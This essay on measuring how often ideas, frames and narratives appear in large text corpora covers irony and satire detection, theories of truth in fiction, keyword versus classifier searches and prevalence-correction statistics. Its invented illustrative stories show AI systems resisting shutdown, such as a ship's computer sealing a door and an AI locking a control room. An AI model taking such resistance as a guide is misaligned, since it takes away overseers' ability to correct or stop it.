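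On the purpose-written scenes, more than 84% of the models' mistakes about irony were literal readings. A model that takes mockery literally counts the mocker as a believer, which inflates the count of believers. The multiple-choice format also gave the models some help, because the correct interpretation was among the options. In a corpus, a model must first detect that a sentence might not be sincere.

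Satire is harder to detect in single sentences. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) took sentences from Romanian satirical and regular news sites and replaced the names of people, places and organizations with tags. They also made versions that mixed in English, German, French or Italian words, as many Romanians abroad do. Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences.

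On the original Romanian sentences, GPT-5 mini scored 71.3% without special training. On 391 mixed-language sentences that people had checked, models of the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families scored between 55% and 61%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 72.6% on the same sentences after training on labeled examples. The checked sentences are variants of at most 50 originals, so small differences between models mean little. Some older models had a strong bias toward one answer. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, labeled 76% of the factual sentences in the original data as satire, so it would make regular news look like mostly satire.

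A model that scores poorly on isolated sentences might still recognise satire when given the whole article. A satirical article may have many sentences that would be unremarkable in a newspaper, and the joke often depends on who is supposed to have said them. Text search also isolates passages, so a researcher who reads only the hundred words around each match may miss the information needed to recognise the satire.

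People also disagree about irony. In *CEI* (2026), another test of indirect meaning, annotators agreed most on sarcasm, but even there the kappa was only 0.25. The seven models tested averaged 15.2% accuracy on sarcasm, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The results on the sitcom may be much better partly because its writers have to make sure the audience gets the joke, which people posting online don't have to do.

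A better model can reduce only some of this disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with the human coders of earlier studies. In the studies whose coders agreed relatively well, the models' agreement with a human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that people disagreed about. If readers can't agree whether an author was joking, the right label is "unclear", and a count of sincere statements should come with the number of unclear ones.

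### What a story asserts

A reader can understand every sentence in a work of fiction correctly and still be unsure whether anyone has claimed anything. In the influential paper *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis argues that a storyteller pretends to report facts he knows, normally without meaning to deceive. When Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that a detective called Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, he was pretending to know about such a man, not asserting that he existed.

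Lewis then asks what makes a claim true in a story, including claims the text never states. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, a claim is true in a story if, among the worlds where somebody tells that same story as known fact, it holds in the ones that differ least from ours. No Holmes story has to state that Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo for this to be true in the stories, because nothing in them gives us a reason to change the map of London.

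The same test works for the story about Marta and the ship. In worlds otherwise like ours, people reach for a master switch to turn something off, and a voice that seals the door and answers "Not tonight" is refusing. So it is true in the story that the ship's computer resists. Labelers who apply this test are answering a fairly definite question, even though the sentence "the ship's computer resists" appears nowhere in the text.

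What is true in a story sometimes depends on where its background facts come from. In one of the stories, Holmes concludes that a snake killed its victim after climbing down a bell rope. Lewis cites an argument that a snake of that species could not have climbed a rope. If the facts of real zoology hold in the story, Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offers a second version of his account, which takes the background from what people in the author's community generally believed. This avoids attributing to Holmes a mistake that neither Conan Doyle nor his readers had in mind. Old stories about thinking machines raise the same problem, because a modern engineer might know that the computer in the story could never have worked.

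Gregory Currie replied in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990) that a claim is true in a story if an informed reader would reasonably infer that the story's fictional author believes it. The fictional author is an imagined person who tells the story as fact, and need not share the real author's views. One advantage of this account is that it allows for plots that contradict themselves, since a person can have inconsistent beliefs. Lewis has to work with repaired, consistent versions of such plots because no possible world contains a contradiction.

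Currie's account also allows the fictional author to differ from the narrator, so it can handle narrators who are lying or deluded. Suppose the guard on the night shift turns out to have imagined everything. A reader would infer that the fictional author does not believe him, so it would not be true in the story that any AI fights for its servers. A search would still find his opening sentence, and a classifier that reads only the first page would probably label the story as being about a machine that resists.

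Both accounts determine what a story depicts, but not what its real author endorses. The story about the ship depicts one computer that resists on one night. Its author has asserted nothing about real computers, and even within the story it may be false that machines in general behave this way. The three sentences about Marta could be written as a warning that real machines could do the same, or as a parody of such warnings. The author might also simply want an exciting scene.

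A story can also support a claim that nobody asserts. In a later postscript, Lewis suggested that a story about a dignified beggar could show that such a person is possible. Similarly, a story about a machine that resists its engineers might show that the idea makes sense, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction that a machine will do this.

For some purposes the author's endorsement may not matter. Readers can pick up an expectation about machines from many thrillers whose authors don't share it, and a language model trained on stories about AI may do so too. Depictions are therefore worth counting, but adding them to the assertions in essays does not give the number of texts whose authors believe that AI resists shutdown. A researcher who labels depiction and endorsement separately can count either one.

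### Finding requests for fiction

To apply these labels in a large collection, a researcher first has to find the fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) does this for conversations between people and ChatGPT, to find out how often users ask for stories, role-play, fan fiction and other invented material. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 with 573,453 conversations in English. WildChat users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

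Gupta and colleagues first searched the users' messages for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene". These matched 200,334 conversations, or 35%. Some matches had nothing to do with fiction, because "script" can also mean a short computer program. Some requests for fiction contained none of the four words, such as one that began "Make a fictional article about Matthew Broderick".

They then had a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read the first three exchanges of each conversation and decide whether the user was asking for fiction. The instructions defined fiction broadly, as imaginative or speculative content or content not grounded in real-world facts, and gave one example, a user who asks what would happen if Arya, a character in *Game of Thrones*, were a lady. The model labeled 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as requests for fiction.

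To check the labels, all three researchers read 300 random conversations. They agreed very well, with an average kappa of 0.90. Compared with their consensus, the model had 97% precision and 94% recall. It did worse on finer categories, with 85% recall for fan fiction and 69% for sexually explicit requests. If about a third of the 300 conversations were requests for fiction, the 94% recall reflects only about six missed cases, so the true figure could easily be a few points higher or lower.

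The classifier's total also depends partly on lexical search. Before running the model, Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that contained terms typical of other uses, including "python", "linux", "cover letter" and "email". This saved money on a job that still cost almost $1,000. The filter probably removed few requests for fiction, but it would exclude a request for a love story told through emails. If the 300 conversations were drawn only from the remaining ones, the recall figure does not account for such losses.

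The two totals differ by 5,063 conversations, less than 1% of the collection. One might take this as evidence that four keywords work about as well as a language model. But Gupta and colleagues report in a footnote that the two sets overlapped by only about 50%. They don't define this measure, and there are two natural readings of it:

| Meaning of "50% overlap" | In both sets | Keywords only | Classifier only |
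|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each set is also in the other | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | about 95,000 |
| Shared conversations are half of all those in either set | about 132,000 | about 68,000 | about 63,000 |

On either reading, the totals are close because the keywords produced about as many false matches as misses. The keywords are clearly better than chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 68,000 conversations. But they are still a poor way to find the fiction, because if the classifier is nearly right, as the check suggests, between a third and a half of the conversations they returned were not fiction.

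The 34% also depends heavily on whether conversations or users are counted. More than 80% of the fiction conversations came from 2% of the users who asked for fiction. One person started nearly the same story about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. Unlike the computer that sent the pager messages, this person wanted what the words expressed, so the conversations belong in a count of requests, but they would badly distort an estimate of how many people ask for fiction.

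A plausible total therefore does not validate a method. Someone with only the keyword count could have seen that it was close to the classifier's 34%, or to an earlier estimate for WildChat, and concluded that the search worked. The errors would have shown up in the answer to a further question, such as how much of the fiction is erotic, because the search results included many requests for computer code and left out a large share of the stories.

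## Frames and narratives spread across a text or a corpus

Frames and narratives depend on how the parts of a text fit together and on what its author left out. Unlike a claim that an author quotes or mocks, they often can't be found in any single sentence. Some become visible only when a reader compares many texts.

### Two reports with the same words

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. His example is American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the Cold War, which presented the wars as a problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in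 a text may contribute to none of them.

The council that shut down its AI pilot scheme could be the subject of either of these invented reports:

> Errors by the AI delayed hundreds of benefit claims. The council shut down the scheme, and staff now handle the claims.

> The council shut down the AI scheme over errors. Staff now handle the benefit claims, and hundreds are delayed.

| Function | First report | Second report |
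|---|---|---|
| Problem | The AI made errors that delayed claims | People are waiting for their benefits |
| Cause | The AI | The council's decision |
| Moral judgment | Not stated, but the council seems prudent | Not stated, but the council seems rash |
| Remedy | Let staff do the work | Not stated, but restoring the AI might help |

The reports have the same content words, so a query for any combination of these words matches both or neither. Both reports can be accurate if claims were late before and after the shutdown and each reporter mentions only one of the delays.

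The topic is the same in both, so the frame must be something else. A frame also differs from a stance. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Media Frames Corpus* that supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage may both try to present it as a matter of politics, law or ethics. Similarly, two councilors could both treat the AI scheme as a question of cost and disagree about whether it saves money.

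### One plot in different words

A narrative is a pattern of agents and connected events that can recur with different names, settings and words. Here is a short AI revolt:

> Engineers built an AI to run a power station. It grew more capable every week and began to ignore commands. When they tried to shut it down, it locked the control room. A technician finally cut the cable.

The golem of Jewish folklore is a clay man whom his maker brings to life. An invented golem tale can follow the same plot:

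> A rabbi shaped a man out of river clay and woke him with a word written on his forehead, so that he would fetch water. The creature grew taller each day and stopped listening. The rabbi reached up to rub out the word, but a clay hand closed around his wrist. His daughter reached around from behind and wiped the word away.

The two stories have no content words in common, but their parts correspond:

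| Part of the plot | AI story | Golem story |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | engineers | rabbi |
| Servant | AI | clay man |
| Task | run a power station | fetch water |
| Loss of control | ignores commands | stops listening |
| Attempt to stop it | they try to shut it down | he tries to rub out the word |
| Resistance | locks the control room | grabs his wrist |
| Outcome | a technician cuts the cable | his daughter wipes off the word |

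YARN, a program from *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026), builds a similar table automatically. It divides each story into short units, gives them more abstract labels, and pairs the units of one story with those of the other.

Stories with almost the same words can also have different plots. If "locked" becomes "unlocked" in the first story, the AI lets the engineers in instead of resisting them. A search based on shared words would rate this version as nearly identical to the original and the golem tale as unrelated.

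Whether the golem tale belongs in a count depends on what the count is for. It has the plot of a machine revolt but no machine. A researcher counting stories in which a servant turns on its maker should include it, but one studying what people write about computers should not.

### What writers leave out

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes, people chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of those told that one program would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same program, only 22% did. The outcome is the same, but the first description leaves the reader to work out the 400 deaths, and the second leaves out the 200 survivors.

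Entman argues that most frames are defined by what they omit as well as by what they include. An omission leaves no string for a lexical search to match. A researcher can search for documents that contain one word and lack another, but almost every document lacks almost every word, and a word may be missing only because it is irrelevant to the document's subject. To decide whether an absence is an omission, someone has to judge what the author could reasonably have included.

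A single document may not provide enough evidence to identify a frame. Before the Gulf War, according to Entman, American news presented only two remedies for Iraq's aggression, immediate war or sanctions with war likely later. Political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for other options, such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. An article favoring sanctions and one favoring war took opposite stances within the same frame. Either writer might have left out negotiation for lack of space, so the frame becomes apparent only when many articles omit it.

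Lexical search can help only after somebody has noticed such a gap. The word "negotiation" was probably rare in articles about what to do in Iraq, and a count could confirm this. But some matches might come from writers who mention negotiation only to dismiss it.

Other frames exist only in the proportions of different kinds of stories. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 reports on accidents with AI systems, and in 90 of them the cause is a careless operator. Every report may be accurate, and no reporter has claimed that such accidents are usually the operator's fault, but regular readers could still come to believe it. If investigators blame operators for only half of all AI accidents, the newspaper's choice of which accidents to report has misled those readers.

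It makes little sense to count how many of the 100 documents contain this frame, because none states it, 90 contribute to it and the other ten weaken it. A program that labels documents one at a time cannot find the frame, however accurate its labels are. It can label the cause given in each report, and a researcher can then describe the collection as a whole by comparing its distribution of causes with another newspaper's or with the accident records, but the result is not a measure of the frame's prevalence.

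### Labeling frames in news articles

Most attempts to measure frames avoid this difficulty by labeling only what a single article conveys. For the Media Frames Corpus, Card and colleagues had 19 students label thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The students used 15 categories meant to fit any policy issue, including economics, morality, legality, and health and safety, as well as "other". They marked every category present in an article, highlighted the passages that suggested each one, and chose one primary frame for the whole article.

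The annotators seldom highlighted the same passages. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. Card and colleagues consider this version of alpha too harsh, because it squares the length of any mismatch and the guidelines gave little advice on where a passage should begin or end. But some disagreements were about meaning. A *Denver Post* editorial opens by describing the arguments of people who want stricter immigration policies, and one student labeled that paragraph as policy prescription while another labeled it as public opinion. Card and colleagues regard many such differences as valid readings and want to preserve them.

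The supplement to *The Media Frames Corpus* reports an alpha of 0.78 for the primary frame after pairs of students had discussed their disagreements. The test compared the final choices of two pairs, but it somewhat overstates their agreement because, when the first pair had agreed from the start, the second pair did not judge the article and the first pair's choice counted for both. The students also saw articles cut to about 225 words, so they often could not tell whether a point that seemed to be missing came later.

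More specific frames are not necessarily easier to label. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) uses eight frames about time. For English sentences, annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.61 on whether any of the eight frames was present and averaged 0.49 on the individual frames.

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of frame analysis on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers read a sample of articles and defined seven frames, such as public health failure, racial disparities and global relations. Before labeling frames, they labeled 500 articles as relevant (substantially about mpox) or not. Both then labeled 100 articles for the presence of each frame, and one labeled another 400 to train the programs.

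The simplest program in the test, a Naïve Bayes classifier, learns from labeled examples how strongly each word points to a label and ignores word order. It works like a keyword list with weights. DeBERTa, a neural model, reads words in context and also learned from the labels. Claude Sonnet 4, a large language model released in 2025, received only instructions. The table shows Cohen's kappa, between the two people in the first two rows and between the program and one of them in the others:

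| Labeler | Relevance | Frames (average) |
|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| People, second round | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Word counts were excellent for finding articles about mpox but poor for identifying how those articles framed it. The classifier's frame labels matched the human ones 83% of the time, but a program that labeled every frame absent would have matched 80% of the time, because an average frame was present in only 20% of the articles.

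Words carried some information about the most common frame, sexual stigma and how the virus spreads, on which Naïve Bayes scored 0.55 and Claude 0.47. On global relations, Naïve Bayes scored −0.02, slightly worse than chance. It scored only 0.23 on the frame covering racial disparities and the debate over whether the name "monkeypox" is stigmatizing, although writers can hardly discuss these topics without distinctive words. Claude scored 0.95 on that frame. The small training set may partly explain Naïve Bayes's failures. If this frame was as common in the training articles as in the test, the classifier had only about 48 examples of it to learn from.

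The test did not cover frames that depend on omission, because Kunjar and colleagues told the labelers to look for explicit signs and ignore connotations. The choice of frames also affects the result. A language model's own list of 11 frames covered five of the researchers' seven. Even when frames on the two lists had similar names, the model applied them to different articles. Its "global health cooperation" concerned obstacles to health care worldwide, whereas the researchers' "global relations" also included calls to put national interests first.

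Frames and narratives can overlap, because a story's villain is often also the cause of the problem. The AI is the villain in the first report about the council, and the council is the villain in the second. *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023) therefore labels 428 news articles with both their frames and the narrative roles of the people and groups in them.

### Finding stories and matching plots

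A researcher has to find the stories before matching their plots. Online, stories are often mixed with other text in the same post, as Antoniak, Mire and colleagues found when they labeled 502 Reddit posts and comments for *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (2023).

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, extended this work to Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of 3 trillion tokens. They treat narrative as a matter of degree, with separate scores for features such as conflict, how much a passage presents events through a character's perspective, and how firmly it places the reader in a time and place. They first scored 400 three-sentence passages by hand. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, averaged 0.75 for character features and 0.69 for setting features. The language model Gemma then labeled 25,000 passages,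 and smaller models trained on Gemma's labels scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. The smaller models' alpha with the human labels averaged 0.68 across character and setting features.

Topic alone does not determine these features. On average, scores varied 92% as much among documents on one topic as in the whole collection. Sorting documents by format, such as tutorial or personal blog, reduced the variation only to 89%. *Social Story Frames* (2025) found that Reddit communities about makeup and about building computers can use stories in similar ways, which comparing meaning alone does not reveal.

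Johnson and colleagues measure how story-like a passage is, but not which story it tells. The AI revolt and the golem tale might get similar scores, but an unrelated story about a lost dog might get the same score too. Three-sentence passages are also too short to contain most plots. The scores don't show how common narrative is in Dolma either, because about three-quarters of the sample came from passages that a classifier had rated as probably narrative.

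*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a plot-matching competition in which programs decide which of two stories is more similar to a third. In an example from the guidelines, the third story is about Anna, who loses her purse, and Dan, who finds and returns it. In one of the two candidates, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself after a long search. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen pulls it up with a magnet and returns it. Alex's story is the better match for Anna's, although a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is.

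The data for SemEval-2026 Task 4 consist of 1,039 sets of three short plot summaries from Wikipedia. Annotators judged which of two stories was closer to the third, considering the theme, the course of action and the outcome. The guidelines included a warning that stories with similar themes can end in opposite ways, according to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a description of one competing program. Annotators agreed only somewhat on which story was closer (alpha 0.33) and hardly at all on which of the three aspects had influenced them (alpha between 0.05 and 0.11).

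| Method | Correct on 400 test sets |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Shared words | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 67% |
| Best program | 78% |

Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator would also be right 78% of the time. All these figures come from hard cases, because the organizers kept only sets on which two language models disagreed. In a pilot without this filter, language models did very well. The organizers also favored pairs of stories whose plots seemed more alike than their wording, which put the word-overlap method at a disadvantage. That method would probably do better on ordinary stories, which often share a setting when they share a plot.

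Even a perfect program for this task could not count how often a plot appears in a corpus. It would show that the golem tale is closer to the AI revolt than some third story is, but counting requires a rule for how much of the plot a story must contain to qualify. Using a language model to compare every document in a large corpus with a target story would also take too much computation, so a search would have to turn each document into a vector once and compare the vectors. When programs had to work this way, the best one in the competition was right 72% of the time.

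### Whether word patterns reveal frames or topics

Many researchers who study frames in large collections of text use word patterns anyway, and Entman's paper gives some support for this. He lists the presence or absence of keywords and stock phrases among the signs of a frame. He also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a term such as "affirmative action" can convey a frame by itself, and adds that people who avoid an accepted term risk being misunderstood.

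Topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, are a popular way to look for such signs. In *News Frame Analysis*, Walter and Ophir (2019) argue that topics can serve as elements of frames. Their method links topics that tend to appear in the same articles and treats each cluster of linked topics as a frame. *Topic modeling for frame analysis* (2022), a study of climate change coverage in Indian and American media, argues that topics are a useful proxy for frames if the researcher defines frames as connections between concepts, the texts all concern one theme, and someone checks that the topics work as frames.

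Critics reply that a group of words shows what an article is about, but not what the writer wants readers to think of it. Chan, Freudenthaler and Müller (2024), in *Developing a synthetic news corpus to validate generic frame detection methods*, argue that a frame always includes such an intention, even if the journalist has adopted it without noticing. They also explain how a method can seem to detect frames when it detects only topics. Episodic framing presents an issue through a particular event or person, while thematic framing puts it in a wider context. One study of American television found that crime stories were more often episodic and terrorism stories more often thematic, so a program that only separates crime from terrorism will seem to detect both frames fairly well.

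The program can miss a change in coverage even if its total was right before the change. Suppose it labels all crime stories as episodic and all terrorism stories as thematic. If 80 of 100 crime stories and 20 of 100 terrorism stories are really episodic, its total of 100 episodic stories is correct. If reporters then begin to cover terrorism one attacker at a time, and 60 of the 100 terrorism stories become episodic, the true total rises to 140 while the program still reports 100. Word patterns can therefore mislead even researchers who accept that the level is wrong and only want to compare periods or newspapers.

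The evidence mostly favors the critics when a collection covers many subjects. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) lists the words that are unusually common in each of the Media Frames Corpus categories. The cultural identity category should concern a group's customs or values in relation to a policy issue, but its words include "theater", "museum", "gallery", "saturdays" and "212", a New York area code. These seem to come from event listings. Human labels may have a similar problem, since critics cited in *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) object that a category as broad as "economic" may not separate frames from issues.

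Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which a topic model found frames in a narrowly focused collection but only topics in a broader one. In *Capturing a News Frame*, Eisele, Heidenreich and colleagues (2023) tested three methods on Austrian newspapers' coverage of the European Union. A classifier trained on labeled articles agreed best with human coders, followed by an ordinary topic model. A topic model steered with keywords did worst, and the researchers concluded that it seems unfit for frame analysis. Searching with whole sentences also has limits. In *Semantic Matching Against a Corpus* (2018), researchers used example sentences from the Media Frames codebook as queries. They did not expect high recall, because many of the labeled passages are far from the examples in meaning.

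All these tests depend on human labels, which may be wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore had writers produce news articles with assigned frames, so they knew each article's intended frame. They combined frames and topics so that neither predicted the other. Their preliminary results suggest that human coders may also be inaccurate, so some of the computers' apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

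Word patterns are therefore most defensible when a study covers a single issue, the frames have distinctive vocabularies, and there is a sample of human labels to check against. A pretraining corpus covers many issues, so a researcher would first have to select the texts about one of them. Kunjar and colleagues did this by searching for "mpox" or "monkeypox", which works well for a disease with two names. A similar search for terms such as "AI" and "robot" would exclude the golem tale, so no one would examine its plot.

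## From matches to a frequency estimate

A search for an idea misses some texts that contain it and matches others that don't. A researcher who knows how often each error happens can in principle correct the count to recover the true frequency. The arithmetic is simple, but measuring the error rates is much harder, and for a rare idea a small mistake in them can be larger than the frequency itself.

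### The arithmetic of a flagged rate

Take a corpus of N documents in which an idea has prevalence p. The query matches a share r of the documents that contain the idea (its recall) and a share f of the documents that don't (its false-positive rate). The pN documents with the idea produce rpN matches, and the other (1 − p)N documents produce f(1 − p)N. Adding these and dividing by N gives the flagged rate q:

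q = rp + f(1 − p)

In the toy corpus of ten documents, the query matched two of the five documents with the idea and one of the five without it, so r is 0.4 and f is 0.2. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the share of documents that the query matched.

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

For the toy corpus, this is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5, the true prevalence. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels assigned by language models, estimating r and f from a sample that people have also labeled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

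### Keywords and a language model on the same papers

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, used two methods to label each paper in a large set by whether it involved AI. All the papers acknowledged the use of a supercomputer or similar facility. One method searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords for 203 terms, such as "neural network" and "genetic algorithm". The other used the language model Gemma 2 to label each paper from its full text.

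| | Model: AI | Model: not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords: AI | 8,692 | 2,254 |
| Keywords: not AI | 5,312 | 105,275 |

If the model's labels are correct, 14,004 of the 121,533 papers involve AI, a prevalence of 11.5%. The keywords found 8,692 of these, so their recall is 62%. They flagged 10,946 papers in total, so their precision is 79%. The 2,254 papers they flagged wrongly are 2.1% of the 107,529 papers without AI, which is the false-positive rate. Applying the correction to the flagged rate of 9.0% necessarily gives 11.5%, because r and f come from the same papers. The correction is useful when r and f come from a small labeled sample and q comes from a much larger corpus.

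The comparison disadvantaged the keyword search, which covered only each paper's summary information, while the model processed the full text. Some of the 5,312 papers the search missed may well use one of the 203 terms in the body text.

Gemma 2's labels can also be wrong. Bianchini and colleagues read 200 of the papers it had labeled as AI and confirmed 195, but this check could not reveal AI papers that it had missed. They also had a newer model, Gemma 3, label 500 random papers, and the two models agreed on 93.6% of them. Gemma 2 and the keywords agreed on 93.8%, so the two models disagreed with each other about as often as Gemma 2 disagreed with the keywords.

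Some disagreements are probably about what counts as AI. The keyword list includes "image processing" and "objective function", which appear in many papers that don't involve machine learning. But it also includes "genetic algorithm", which many researchers would call AI. If half of the 2,254 supposed false positives were AI papers, the false-positive rate would fall from 2.1% to 1.1%, but recall would rise only from 62% to 65%.

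### Why rare ideas are harder

A false-positive rate of 2.1% does little harm when one paper in nine involves AI. Suppose a query with the same recall and false-positive rate looks for an idea with a prevalence of 0.1%. In a million documents, the results would be:

| | Documents | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| With the idea | 1,000 | 621 |
| Without the idea | 999,000 | 20,941 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 21,562 |

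The search flags about 2.2% of the documents, more than 20 times the true prevalence. Its precision has fallen from 79% to 3%, although the query works exactly as well as before. Precision depends on how common the content is, so a value measured in one corpus does not carry over to another. This may partly explain why the precision of Elazar and colleagues' pattern for email addresses varied so much between corpora.

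A query for a rare idea would usually have a lower false-positive rate than this, because its words would be rarer than "neural network". At the same recall and a prevalence of 0.1%, half of its matches would be correct if it matched only about one in 1,600 of the documents without the idea. Researchers can often achieve this by making the query more specific, but that usually lowers recall.

The correction also fails unless the false-positive rate is known very precisely. With a flagged rate of 2.156%, assuming a false-positive rate of 2.0% gives a prevalence of 0.26%, and assuming 2.2% gives −0.07%, which is impossible. Even measuring the false-positive rate on the 107,529 papers that Gemma 2 labeled as not AI would determine it only to within about 0.09 percentage points. The prevalence would then be uncertain by about 0.14 points, more than the 0.1% to be estimated.

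Correction can produce impossible estimates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a given catalog. For a collection of films, the labeled sample contained only three titles from outside the catalog, so the false-positive rate depended on those three. After correction, three of the four estimates were below zero.

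The difference r − f, known as Youden's J, measures how well a query separates the two kinds of documents. It is 1 for a perfect query and 0 for one that matches both kinds equally often. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples the variance.

### Comparing genres and periods

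Comparisons between counts that are too low are safe only if the search misses the same share everywhere, but researchers who know their counts are too low often still trust them. When false positives are negligible, the flagged rate is rp (recall times true prevalence), so the ratio between two flagged rates is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the recalls.

Suppose 1% of news articles and 1% of short stories contain the idea that an AI resists shutdown. Journalists tend to name what they are writing about, so a query might have a recall of 80% in news. Fiction writers often show the event without naming it, as in the story about Marta and the ship, so recall there might be 30%. The search would flag 0.8% of the articles and 0.3% of the stories, and the idea would look 2.7 times as common in news. Even if the idea were twice as common in fiction as in news, the search would flag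 only 0.6% of the stories, and the idea would still look more common in news.

A search also misses an idea in texts written before the word for it existed, as with Milton and "originality". Later, the idea seems to fade when writers start using new words for it.

Correcting each group with its own error rates solves this problem but requires labeling a sample from each group. Fiedler tested the shortcut of measuring the rates once and reusing them, with language models that graded two other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In biology, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one case, sharing error rates between the two models led to a corrected estimate that favored the worse model with high confidence. In a simulation with a large gap in J, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. Correcting a count from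 fiction with error rates measured on news carries the same risk.

Recall can also be fairly even. To find papers whose authors had used a supercomputer, Bianchini and colleagues searched the acknowledgments for terms such as "supercomputer" and "HPC" (high-performance computing). They tested the search on papers by registered users of facilities in Strasbourg and Turin, using a language model to read the full texts. The search found 150 of the 216 papers that reported using a supercomputer, with no false positives. Most of the missed papers mentioned the machine in another section.

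Recall was 70% in Strasbourg and 62% in Turin, and the missed papers did not differ significantly from the others in field, citations or novelty. Here a researcher could reasonably divide the count by about 0.7. However, the sample had only 66 missed papers across some 20 fields, so it could easily hide moderate differences between fields. The method probably works because the target is a concrete fact that authors report in conventional words.

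### Bounding what the search missed

To measure recall, someone has to read documents that the search did not return. Suppose a reader checks 10,000 of these at random and finds none with the idea. If a share m of all the documents the search missed or excluded contain the idea, the chance of finding none is (1 − m)^10,000. This chance is 5% when m is about 0.03%, so at 95% confidence the share could still be that high. In general, if a reader finds nothing in n documents, the share could be as high as about 3/n.

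The corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed have about 6 billion documents, so 0.03% of them is 1.8 million. If the search had correctly found 600,000 documents, its recall could be anything from 25% to 100%. To bring the upper limit down to 1,800 missed documents, someone would have to read 10 million unflagged documents without finding one that the search should have flagged.

Finding a few missed documents doesn't narrow the range much. Finding three in 10,000 would suggest that the search had missed 1.8 million, with a 95% range of about 370,000 to 5.3 million.

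Researchers can look for missed documents where they expect to find them, as Blair and Maron did in the lawyers' database. This finds more missed documents than random sampling does for the same effort, but it gives only a minimum for how many the search missed. To set a maximum, researchers need a random sample that includes the parts of the corpus where they expect to find few.

Reading samples of both matches and unflagged documents also gives a direct estimate of prevalence:

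p = q × precision + (1 − q) × m

For the idea with a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 matches would contain about 58 documents that express the idea, and a sample of 10,000 unflagged documents would contain about four. Those four would represent 38% of all occurrences of the idea, so most of the uncertainty in the estimate would come from them.

### Keyword filters in front of a classifier

Language models can identify passages by their meaning, but running one on a whole corpus is expensive, so many projects use keywords to select the text it reads. The total recall is the recall of the keywords multiplied by the recall of the model on the selected text. If the keywords match 60% of the relevant passages and the model recognizes 97% of those, the project finds 58% of the total, and a perfect model would raise that only to 60%.

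In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used this design to study what British companies write about AI. They collected 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies and kept only passages that contained a term from a fixed list, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or the name of an AI product. Gemini 3 Flash then labeled these 24,189 passages, for example as describing a use of AI or a risk from it.

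Jaworski and Sutton checked the model's labels against 474 passages that a person had labeled, and the model's recall was between 91% and 97%. But all 474 passages had already passed the keyword filter, so these figures don't account for relevant passages that the filter removed. They acknowledge that the filter misses companies that write about "intelligent systems" without calling them AI.

They also point out that their rates are not strict minimums, because the model makes false positives too. At its measured precision and recall for risk, it would have applied that label to about 120 of the 474 passages, although only 101 should have had it. If the filter had let through about 85% of all passages about AI risk, the passages it missed would offset this overcount. If it had let through a smaller share, the total would be too low. The researchers did not estimate the filter's recall, so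 nobody knows whether the total is too high or too low.

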